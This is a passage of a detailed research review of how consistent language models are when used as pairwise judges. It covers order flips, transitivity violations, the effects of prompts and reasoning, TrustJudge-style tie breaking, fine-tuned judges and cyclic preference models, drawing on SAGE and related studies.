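| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 1.33 | 26.9% | 4.35 | 93% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 1.49 | 33.1% | 5.18 | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 1.92 | 38.8% | 6.08 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 1.76 | 39.6% | 6.36 | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 2.45 | 41.3% | 6.44 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 2.09 | 41.5% | 6.57 | 95% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 | 98% |
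| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 2.38 | 46.7% | 7.45 | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 4.43 | 46.4% | 7.69 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 2.49 | 46.0% | 7.76 | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 2.50 | 50.2% | 7.87 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 | 97% |

Flip rates depend about as much on the answers being compared as on the judge. For most judges, the rate roughly triples from the easy set to the hard set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flips slightly more often on the hard set than Llama 3.1 8B does on the easy set.

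GPT-5-Chat flipped on 44% of hard pairs and came eighth out of 13, although the paper's abstract groups GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top performer that is inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure is right for Gemini. GPT-5-Chat flipped less often than Llama 3.1 8B on hard maths questions (29% of pairs against 65%), but more often on questions about following precise instructions (57% against 50%).

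Llama's overall rate of 57% on the hard set is higher than the 50% expected from coin flips with no ties. Llama either often favours one position or declares ties erratically.

The two best judges on the hard set are both Gemini models, and a Gemini model wrote the answers. To test whether the source of the answers matters, Feng and colleagues generated a second hard set with Qwen3 235B. They report results for only one judge, whose flip rate went from 38.8% to 38.6%. It is apparently Qwen3 4B, since the original scores match, so the test can't rule out an advantage for Gemini judges on Gemini's answers. Still, the Qwen judge gained almost nothing from judging Qwen's answers, and the Gemini judges also led on the easy set.

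### SAGE's global score is mostly order flips

In practice, the number of changes and the flip rate are nearly the same measurement, because flips alone make the number of changes per question at least 15 times the flip rate. Feng and colleagues nonetheless present the number of changes as a global measure of logical coherence, in contrast to the flip rate, which is measured one pair at a time.

For GPT-5-Chat on the hard set, that minimum is 15 × 0.436 = 6.54, and the actual score is 6.70, so contradictions between different pairs account for only 0.16 changes per question. Across the 13 judges, flips account for 89% to 98% of the changes on the hard set and 94% to 99% on the easy set.

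The small remainder limits how common one kind of contradiction can be. A question adds to the remainder only if it needs at least one change beyond those forced by flips. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most about 2% of easy questions and a third of hard questions can have needed such a change.

A small remainder does not prove transitivity, though, because flips hide contradictions. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever answer comes first when comparing A with C. Changing one of the two verdicts on A and C gives a perfect ranking, but the flip already required that change, so the contradiction adds nothing to the remainder. A contradiction usually adds to the remainder only if all three pairs have consistent verdicts.

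If flips were independent, all three pairs would be consistent in 42% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's hard triads and 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Llama's remainder is smaller than Gemini's (0.27 changes against 0.33), but Llama had far fewer chances to produce this kind of contradiction.

Hard maths questions are a partial exception, with flips accounting for only 79% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's changes and 82% of DeepSeek-R1's. This may be because several answers reach the same correct result, so the judge ties them in both orders. Consistent ties can produce inequality violations that flips don't explain.

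SAGE is therefore good evidence that stronger judges are less sensitive to order, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they are more transitive. Counting violating triads, with flips recorded as ties, would measure transitivity better and would require no new verdicts.

### Size within a family

Wang and colleagues' Llama results show the clearest effect of size. As the judge grew from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the share of four-answer subsets with a violation fell from 32% to 7%.

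The trend is less clear in their other model families. They say that larger models are generally less inconsistent, but that Gemma 2 9B did better than Gemma 2 27B. GPT-3.5-Turbo (14.0%) was only slightly worse than GPT-4o (11.7%) and better than Llama 3.1 8B. This is surprising because GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity in over 20% of triads on AlpacaEval, though the different prompts may explain some of the gap.

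Brocai and Becker compared two sizes from each of three families on school texts and student essays. The larger model had fewer violations in all six comparisons. These are the totals for all kinds of violation:

| Smaller and larger judge | School texts | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini | 10.7%, 9.9% | 15.6%, 13.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B, Ministral 3 14B | 6.6%, 4.9% | 7.5%, 3.6% |
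| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B | 27.2%, 7.8% | 29.3%, 5.8% |

The paper's percentages are consistent with as few as a little over 200 triads per collection. With that few, only the Gemma gaps would clearly exceed the sampling error. Model family also matters. Ministral 3 3B, one of the smallest judges in the study, had fewer violations than GPT-5.4-mini in both collections.

In SAGE, the smallest Qwen3 model (4B) had a lower flip rate than the middle one (30B) on both sets and needed fewer changes. The difference isn't just noise between runs, because the 4B model flipped less often at all five temperatures SAGE tested.

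The exception seems less strange when models are compared by active parameters, the ones used for each token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. It uses about 3.3 billion per token, fewer than the 4B model, while Qwen3 235B uses 22 billion. The hard-set flip rate falls as active parameters increase, from 41% for the 30B model to 39% for the 4B model and 33% for the 235B model. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but "larger" can mean either more total parameters or more active ones.

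### Does more reasoning help?

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning effort in only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has low, medium and high settings. Its consistency on the hard set improved from low to high, but they describe the gain as minor.

Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 gives some further evidence. Both are from the same line of models, but DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length. R1 flipped less often than V3, at 11.5% versus 15.7% on the easy set and 39.6% versus 46.7% on the hard set.

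But that advantage depends on the prompt. The researchers repeated the test, telling the judges to give a verdict without an explanation. On the hard set, V3 improved to 34.9% while R1 got slightly worse, at 41.3%, so V3 became the more consistent of the two.

Here are the hard-set flip rates for some of the judges under both prompts:

| Judge | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
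| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |

On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges flipped more often without an explanation. On the hard set, seven flipped more often and six flipped less often. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, became more consistent without an explanation, and Qwen3 4B hardly changed. These results don't fully fit the paper's conclusion that weaker models need the explanation while the best ones can manage without it. The instruction removes only the written explanation, so models that reason before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, may still have done so.

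Wang and colleagues report the worst result for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, violated transitivity in 44.6% of four-answer subsets, against 20.3% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. By the formula for independent triads, these rates correspond to about 14% and 5.5% of triads. The distilled model's scores also conflicted with its pairwise verdicts on 59% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary model.

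Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics made the model lose its ability to judge. Their output limit of 2,048 tokens could also explain the result, because a model that reasons at length might reach it before giving a verdict. They don't report how often this happened or how they would have counted such cases. Until someone repeats the test with a higher limit, the result is weak evidence against reasoning models in general.

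### Models released in 2026

Newer models did not always do better in the studies that cover several generations. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o formed fewer cycles than the newer Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5. In SAGE, DeepSeek-V3.1 was no more consistent than the older V3 with the standard prompt. Pokharel and colleagues conclude from earlier research that intransitivity gets worse with weaker judges, which fits most of the comparisons by size.

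In the researchers' own tests of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as judges, Llama always formed the fewest cycles when ranking patients and households, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the whole process was repeated.

The best data on 2026 models are the flip rates that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 17 judges at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions, and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

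| Judge | Released | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

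On JudgeBench, the eight judges released in 2026 flipped on an average of 12% of pairs, against 22% for the nine older ones. On MT-Bench, the averages are almost the same, at 9% for the newer judges and 10% for the older ones, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1. A likely reason for the difference between benchmarks is that newer models are better at finding the correct answer, which leads them to the same verdict in either order, while open-ended questions have no single correct answer to find. The older group also includes more small models, so its averages partly reflect size.

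These figures may not show the newer models at their best, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did this to make the comparison fair and to keep long reasoning from cutting off the verdict.

Flip rates give only a rough idea of transitivity. If a study records flips as ties and the judge declares no other ties, an inequality violation requires two flipped pairs in the same triad, so the rate of such violations can't exceed 1.5 times the flip rate. For open-ended questions like those in MT-Bench, the maximum would be about 5% of triads for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for GPT-5.4. The actual rates could be far lower, and the flip rate doesn't set a maximum for the rate of strict cycles.

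Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied cycles in a different kind of choice. They gave 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, pairs of questions and had them answer whichever they preferred. More capable models tended to form fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate.

The trend weakened when the researchers left out models with a strong order bias. Because they randomised the order of each pair, a model that always picked the first question would have made random-looking choices, producing cycles in about 25% of triads. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore just be a fall in order bias. Choosing which question to answer is also a different task from judging which answer is better.

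Published violation rates per triad seem to exist for only two judges released in 2026, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and they were measured on school texts and essays. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, there are flip rates but apparently no counts of violating triads. The strongest public models as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, appear to have no published transitivity results as judges.

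## How much do the prompt and the comparison procedure change the rate?

Changing the prompt can more than double a judge's violation rate, and changing how a study combines the two presentation orders can cut it by four-fifths. Much of both effects seems to come from changes in the number of ties, so a lower rate under a new procedure doesn't mean the judge has become more consistent.

### Six prompts for the same answers

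Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge their closest trio of models (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4) with six different prompts, using the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions and answers each time. The simplest prompt asks only for the identifier of the better answer. The others add a short explanation before the verdict, a checklist, an option to declare a tie, or some combination of these. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a checklist for each instruction, with yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should do.

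| Prompt | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Violations with the tie band | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 60% | 68 (8.4%) | 23 (2.9%) |
| Direct choice, checklist | 59% | 64 (8.0%) | 23 (2.9%) |
| Reasoning first | 71% | 153 (19.0%) | 47 (5.8%) |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 61% | 144 (17.9%) | 92 (11.4%) |
| Reasoning, checklist | 68% | 177 (22.0%) | 52 (6.5%) |
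| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 58% | 193 (24.0%) | 139 (17.3%) |

Reasoning has the clearest effect, since it roughly doubles the violations with or without the tie band.

The paper says that the checklist slightly reduces violations, but the difference is four instructions out of 805 and disappears without the band. When the judge also reasons, there are 24 more violations with the checklist than without it.

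The paper also reports that allowing ties increases violations. This is clearly true without the band, but with the band, the count falls slightly for the reasoning prompt and rises only when the prompt also includes a checklist. This is probably because ties the judge declares remain when the researchers remove the band, while most other ties disappear.

The share of stable pairs also drops from 71% to 61% when ties are allowed. This may mean that allowing ties makes the judge more sensitive to order, but the drop may also come partly from how stability is defined. A pair counts as stable only if the judge favours the same answer in both orders, so a pair that the judge calls a tie both times may count as unstable.

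### Does reasoning turn order flips into ties?

Reasoning increased violations, even though it made verdicts more stable under order swapping, which should have meant fewer ties and fewer violations. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes the judge's probabilities more extreme.

Xu and colleagues average the judge's probabilities from the two orders, so a flip becomes a tie only when the judge is about equally confident both times. Its confidence may well differ between the orders when it chooses without reasoning first. But once a judge has written reasoning that concludes A is better, it is almost certain to name A as the winner. If its reasoning favors A in one order and B in the other, its probabilities for A might be 0.999 and 0.001, which average to 0.5. Reasoning could therefore reduce the number of flips while turning nearly all the remaining ones into ties.

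This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the probabilities for the reasoning prompts, but the published counts fit it well. If flips were independent across the three pairs, exactly two pairs would flip on about 233 instructions with direct choice and 146 with reasoning. If every flip became a tie, each of those instructions would have an inequality violation. Instructions with at least one unstable pair actually had 67 violations with direct choice and 152 with reasoning. So most flips probably didn't end as ties with direct choice, while the reasoning count is about what we would expect if nearly all of them did.

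The counts without the tie band also fit this explanation. Without the band, tiny differences around 0.5 would decide the flipped pairs. If they decided them at random, a quarter of the triads with two or three flips would become strict cycles. That would be about 42 instructions, and the actual count is 46.

Ties can't fully explain this, though. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues counted only cycles, yet the share of five-summary sets with a cycle still rose from 9% to 36% when the judges reasoned first. Perhaps the written reasoning emphasises different criteria for different pairs. Similarly, Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklist doesn't help a judge that reasons because the reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the list.

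Reasoning doesn't always lead to near-certain verdicts. Wang and colleagues give an example where a judge explains that answer B is much better, then gives B a probability of only 64%.

### Violations when the order makes no difference

The same experiment shows how many violations remain when order does not affect the winner. The table separates instructions on which all three pairs kept the same winner in either order from those on which at least one pair's winner changed.

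| Prompt | Violations, all three pairs stable | Violations, at least one pair unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 1 of 217 (0.5%) | 67 of 588 (11.4%) |
| Direct choice, checklist | 0 of 227 | 64 of 578 (11.1%) |
| Reasoning first | 1 of 301 (0.3%) | 152 of 504 (30.2%) |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 5 of 210 (2.4%) | 139 of 595 (23.4%) |
| Reasoning, checklist | 5 of 268 (1.9%) | 172 of 537 (32.0%) |
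| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 10 of 181 (5.5%) | 183 of 624 (29.3%) |

The number of violations in the middle column stays the same without the tie band, so they are strict cycles. Xu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that order bias isn't the only cause of intransitivity. Direct choice produces a cycle on only one instruction for this trio, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.5%, so the ten cycles under the most elaborate prompt are better evidence.

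The gap between the columns doesn't prove that order bias causes the other violations, because verdicts are more likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and triads of clearly different answers produce few violations anyway.

The same problem affects a second test in the paper, which covers every trio of the 20 models. For each pair in a trio, the researchers measured how much the judge's probability changed when the answers swapped places, then added the three changes to get a total between 0 and 3. The share of violations rose with this total. Order bias may cause violations, or closely matched answers may cause both order bias and violations.

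### Both orders or one random order

Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judge calls as order swapping. For GPT-4-Turbo, order swapping produced between 17% and 44% fewer violations than random order, depending on the trio, with the smallest reduction for the closest trio. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order swapping produced slightly more violations.

Order swapping barely changes the weaker judge's total violations because that judge mostly chose by position. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one pair was unstable. When the order is random, choosing by position is equivalent to choosing at random, which produces strict cycles. Order swapping mostly replaces these cycles with violations that involve ties.

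Xu and colleagues also used their soft measure to calculate how far the models' average win rates depart from the Bradley-Terry model. The deviation was 0.00040 with order swapping and two calls per order, and 0.00054 with one randomly chosen call. The two procedures differ in the number of calls as well as the treatment of order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order swapping.

### Adding the probabilities from both orders

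TrustJudge, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps both orders but doesn't automatically record a flip as a tie. It works as follows:

1. Run the comparison in both orders and read the judge's probabilities for a win for A, a tie and a win for B.
2. Add the two probabilities for each outcome.
3. Record the outcome with the largest sum.

For example:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
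| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The judge picks A in the first order and B in the second, so the usual rule records a tie. TrustJudge records a win for A, because the judge was more confident when it picked A.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the share of four-answer subsets with a violation from 20.3% to 3.8%. If triads are independent, the share of triads with a violation fell from about 5.5% to 1%. The experiment with three separate criteria measured triads directly, and the rate fell from 18.3% to 5.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 19.6% to 8.2% for Gemma 2 27B and from 17.4% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5 32B.

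Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that recording fewer ties could account for nearly all of this reduction, though they don't report the number of ties before and after. Inequality violations, which require two ties, made up 84.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's violations under the usual rule. Removing all of them and changing nothing else would leave a rate of roughly 3%, slightly below TrustJudge's 3.8%.

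Even breaking ties with coin flips would remove most of these violations, because only one of the four possible outcomes for two ties is a strict cycle. Inequality violations affected about 17% of subsets, so coin flips would have left about 4%, plus some new cycles from triads that had one or three ties.

The paper's second method of breaking ties supports the same conclusion. It keeps the verdict from whichever order gives the text lower perplexity, meaning the text is more predictable to the judge. This rule doesn't take into account how strongly the judge preferred either answer, yet it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate to 6.6%, achieving more than four-fifths of the improvement.

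Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts that matched the reference verdicts, rose from 75.7% to 81.7%. But this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference verdict has a winner, so breaking ties raises the score almost automatically. Random guesses would be right half the time, so guessing on 12% of pairs would be enough to gain six points if the judge had tied them all and the reference verdict had a winner in each. That percentage is not implausible for this judge, which flipped its verdict on 22% of even the easy pairs in SAGE.

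The gains were also largest where there were probably the most ties to break. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the most violations of the four main judges, gained 6.9 points, while Llama 3.1 70B, which had the fewest, gained 1.2. The results show that accuracy didn't fall when the violation rate did, but testing whether the summed probabilities identify the better answer would require measuring accuracy on the flipped pairs alone and comparing it with 50%.

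### Fixed rubrics, panels and debates

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges contradict themselves because they apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, a tendency they call "situational preference". To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Order flips fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdict changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

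The first figure supports their explanation, but the second is lower than it should be. Order flips alone force at least 89% of the changes in SAGE's main results, so 16.1% fewer flips should have reduced the changes by at least 14%. If both percentages describe the same runs, the changes that flips don't explain must have become more common. The rubric may not have caused new contradictions, though, because removing flips also exposes contradictions they had hidden.

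Xu and colleagues also had the judge write a fixed checklist for each instruction, but it didn't make GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts any more stable. The benefit of fixed criteria may therefore depend on the judge or on the wording.

Feng and colleagues also combined judges into two panels, one of three strong models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B) and one of three weaker ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1). They compared each panel's combined verdicts with those of its best member.

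| | Flips, easy | Changes, easy | Flips, hard | Changes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strong judge | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 1.02 | 24.5% | 3.90 |
| Best weaker judge | 13.3% | 2.09 | 41.5% | 6.57 |
| Weaker panel | 11.6% | 1.77 | 40.0% | 6.45 |

Both panels used three judges instead of one, but on hard answers they did only 2% to 4% better than their best member. The weaker panel was still far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

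Debate usually raised the flip rate. The researchers used ChatEval, a system in which several copies of one model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and discuss the answers before a verdict. With Qwen3 4B, the flip rate rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy answers and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. It stayed above the level without debate when the researchers used one round instead of two, replaced the psychologist with a member of the general public, or let the copies speak simultaneously.

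The debate made Qwen3 30B less consistent on hard answers too, compared with SAGE's standard prompt, which asks for an explanation. The model flipped on 51.8% of hard pairs with the debate and 41.3% with the standard prompt. The debate did lower the rate from a baseline of 64.9%, but that is also the model's published rate when it gives a verdict without an explanation.

### Paraphrasing the question and discarding cyclic results

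In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) discard the sets with the most cycles and leave the verdicts unchanged.

The researchers started with the 80 questions of MT-Bench and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty models answered all five versions, and each judge compared all 190 pairs of answers to each version. That gave 400 sets of verdicts per judge, 50 for each of MT-Bench's eight categories. For each set, the researchers counted the cycles among three and four answers, including cycles with some ties. They kept the 25 sets with the fewest cycles in each category, then repeatedly drew 20 of these and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to rank the 20 models.

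The main results concern ranking accuracy rather than the cycle rate, which falls automatically when the sets with the most cycles are discarded. The researchers compared each ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones.

| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
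| Paraphrases, fewest cycles kept | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Paraphrases, all sets kept | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Paraphrases, models ranked by majority wins, no filter | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| Original questions only | 0.073 | 0.095 |

Filtering helped on average, but unevenly. With GPT-5 as the judge, the extraction and writing categories account for nearly all of the gain over keeping every set. The leaderboard has no extraction category, so the researchers used its instruction-following ranking instead. For M-Prometheus, counting majority wins without a filter came close to the filtered result.

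The researchers also tested whether paraphrasing matters by replacing the paraphrases with repeated answers to the original question. After the same filtering, the distance was about 0.12 for both judges, worse than with a single answer to each original question. But the models wrote the repeated answers at temperature 1.0 instead of 0, which may have lowered the quality of some. The test therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of paraphrasing.

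A mathematical result in the paper explains why filtering could help. Suppose each verdict is independently correct with probability ½ + p, and a majority vote over t sets decides each pair. As the number of models n grows, the vote recovers the true ranking if t is slightly more than

$$\frac{4 \ln n}{\ln\left(1/(1-4p^2)\right)}$$

If every set is free of cycles, the factor of 4 in the formula becomes 2, which halves the number of sets needed. For 20 models and a judge that is right 90% of the time, the formulas give about 12 sets without filtering and 6 with it.

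With 20 answers and a 10% error rate, however, only about one set in 50 million would have no cycles, so a practical filter has to keep the sets with the fewest cycles.

Majority voting can also merge several judges' verdicts into one graph, but the merged graph can contain cycles even if every judge is transitive (Condorcet's paradox). Deleting verdicts from it until no cycles remain would reduce the cycle rate to zero even if the deleted verdicts were correct, so checking the deletions would require comparison with an outside standard, such as human ratings.

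## How often do comparators trained on preference data violate transitivity?

Training a model to compare answers usually makes its verdicts more consistent, but it is mostly unknown how much of that improvement is a gain in transitivity. The studies of fine-tuned judges measure order flips or the share of answers in non-transitive components. For pairwise reward models, nobody appears to have published a per-triad rate on ordinary answers. (Scalar reward models also learn from preference data, but fixed scores can't form a cycle.)

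### Six fine-tuned judges and their base models

Feng and colleagues tested six fine-tuned judges and the general-purpose models they were built on with SAGE. "Changes" is again the number of verdicts per question, out of 30, that must change to give a consistent ranking.

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Flips, hard set | Changes, hard set | Difference, hard | Difference, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
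| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% → 49.0% | 11.2 → 7.7 | −31% | −54% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% → 75.7% | 11.2 → 11.5 | +2% | −4% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% → 52.8% | 12.4 → 8.2 | −34% | −50% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% → 64.3% | 12.4 → 10.3 | −17% | −13% |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | Mistral 7B | 76.5% → 59.2% | 11.6 → 9.5 | −18% | −5% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 44.0% | 8.9 → 6.6 | −25% | −45% |

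(The last two columns give the difference in changes. The paper prints a 13% fall for JudgeLRM-7B on the hard set, but its own scores give 17%.)

The gains are large partly because the base models perform so poorly. Qwen2.5 7B flipped on 82% of hard pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, so position probably decided most of its verdicts. Even after fine-tuning, M-Prometheus-7B flipped more often than GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3 4B, a small general-purpose model, flipped less often than all six fine-tuned judges.

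JudgeLRM was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about its verdicts, and the effect on its flip rate varied by subject. On the hard set, the 3B version flipped on 91% of factuality pairs, compared with 76% for its base model, while its flip rate on maths barely changed. On the easy set, it also got worse at factuality, but its flip rate on maths fell from 45% to 32%. The 7B version improved far more on safety and maths than on other subjects in the hard set, but got slightly worse at maths in the easy set. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model overfitted to quirks in its training data that the larger one could overcome by reasoning, but two models are too few to test that.

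Order flips alone force 92% to 99% of the changes for these judges and their base models, so the table mainly measures order bias. Results for the remaining changes are mixed. They rose from 0.09 to 0.63 per question for Prometheus-7B-v2.0 and from 0.21 to 0.65 for JudgeLRM-7B, perhaps only because there were fewer flips to mask contradictions.

For Skywork-Critic they fell from 0.27 to 0.04, even though it had more flip-free triads in which a contradiction could appear. At most about 5% of hard questions needed any change beyond those its flips forced. For M-Prometheus-3B they fell from 0.91 to 0.40. In these two cases, fine-tuning probably reduced contradictions between pairs as well as flips.

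### Does a student inherit its teacher's contradictions?

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one. Yu and colleagues ran a controlled test of what happens when those verdicts are inconsistent. Their larger judge was Qwen2.5-Max, whose verdicts put 68% of answers in non-transitive components. It judged pairs of answers that 14 models gave to AlpacaEval's questions, seeing each pair in both orders. They then trained the smaller judge, Qwen2.5 7B, on either all of these verdicts or only those that passed a filter.

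The filter handles one question at a time:

1. Find the strongly connected components in the graph of verdicts.
2. Within each component, rank the answers by how many comparisons they won, counting an order flip as a win for both answers.
3. Keep only the verdicts that agree with the resulting ranking.

Filtering kept about 80% of the verdicts. The researchers trained one student model of each kind on each of AlpacaEval's five parts, then tested all ten on answers from seven other models. On average, 64.3% of answers were in non-transitive components for the students trained on all verdicts, compared with 50.5% for those trained on filtered verdicts. The gap was about as wide on questions from parts a student had not trained on (65.4% against 51.5%).

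Yu and colleagues also removed a random fifth of the verdicts to check whether training on less data could explain the result. The table compares the versions, with each student tested on the part of AlpacaEval it was trained on. The last column shows the results when they repeated the experiment with a prompt that allows ties.

| Judge | No ties allowed | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max (teacher) | 68.0% | 76.6% |
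| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Student, all verdicts | 59.9% | 78.5% |
| Student, random 80% | 60.1% | not tested |
| Student, filtered verdicts | 46.7% | 75.1% |

Random removal made no difference, so it matters which verdicts the student learns from. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, the averages over all five test sets were 60.6% for all verdicts and 48.1% for filtered ones. (Auto-J-13B, an existing fine-tuned judge, scored 56.5% on the same tests.)

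This is good evidence that inconsistent training data makes a student less consistent than it could be. But saying the student "inherits" inconsistency is slightly misleading, because it started out worse than its teacher and even the unfiltered verdicts improved it a lot, though less than the filtered ones did.

It is also unclear which kind of inconsistency the filter reduced. When the teacher flips on a pair, it picks a different winner in each order, so at most one of its two verdicts can agree with the ranking in step 3. If the teacher flipped on 20% to 40% of pairs, flips alone could explain the missing fifth of the data, even if there were no strict cycles. Flips also help hold components together in the test. The students may therefore have mainly become less sensitive to presentation order.

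The component shares are not enough to tell whether the filtered students are more transitive. A share of 64.3% is compatible with violations in about 4% to 61% of triads, and a share of 50.5% with about 3% to 48%. Since Yu and colleagues tested every pair, counting the triads that violate transitivity would answer the question.

When the prompt allowed ties, the advantage of filtering shrank from 13 points to about 3, and the filtered student did worse on one of the five parts. Yu and colleagues attribute that exception to ties. The unfiltered student tied more pairs on that part (10% against 6%), and a group of answers that all tie with each other doesn't count as non-transitive.

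Agreement with human raters rose by 0.6 points, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test has about 650 questions with two answers each, so the gain amounts to roughly four questions. Agreement did not fall with any of the five training sets, which suggests that filtering did no harm, but the gain is too small to show that making a judge more consistent makes it more accurate. The teacher reached only 68.9%, so there was little room for improvement.

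### Cycles in the training data

Some designers of pairwise reward models want them to be able to produce cycles, because a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member's preferences are transitive (Condorcet's paradox). In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), three people each rank three answers transitively, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that predicted this group's preferences perfectly would have to produce the same cycle.

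The method in that paper doesn't need a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the method treats the preference model's output as the payoff in a game between two versions of the language model, and trains towards its equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. The example shows why a cycle may be the right output, but not how often real preference models produce one.

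Zhang and colleagues tested their vector-based General Preference Model more directly by building four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63%.

Zhang and colleagues liken the second result to random guessing, which is a little harsh. Fixed scores can match at most two of the three verdicts in a strict cycle, so the best possible result is 67% if the test includes every pair in each cycle. The Bradley-Terry model came within about five percentage points of that limit in three of the four sets.

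A score of 100% here means that the General Preference Model formed a cycle wherever the researchers had planted one. This tests whether the model can represent cycles. The paper doesn't measure how often the model forms cycles on ordinary answers, and that rate could still be close to zero.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the model can't always represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. In the version with arrows in a plane, A beats B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A's. If one answer beats three others, their arrows all lie within the same half-turn, so they can't go all the way round and form a cycle. Adding dimensions makes the combination possible for some cycles, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there is still some cycle for which the model can't represent such an answer.

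Their own model adds a scalar score to the vector part. The vector part is bounded, so a large enough difference in scores always overrides it, and cycles are possible only among answers with fairly close scores. They tested this on data constructed so that one answer beats three others, which form a cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, which a model would get by ranking the best answer first and guessing the rest, and then to nearly 100% as the model learned the cycle. The two-dimensional General Preference Model never learned the cycle.

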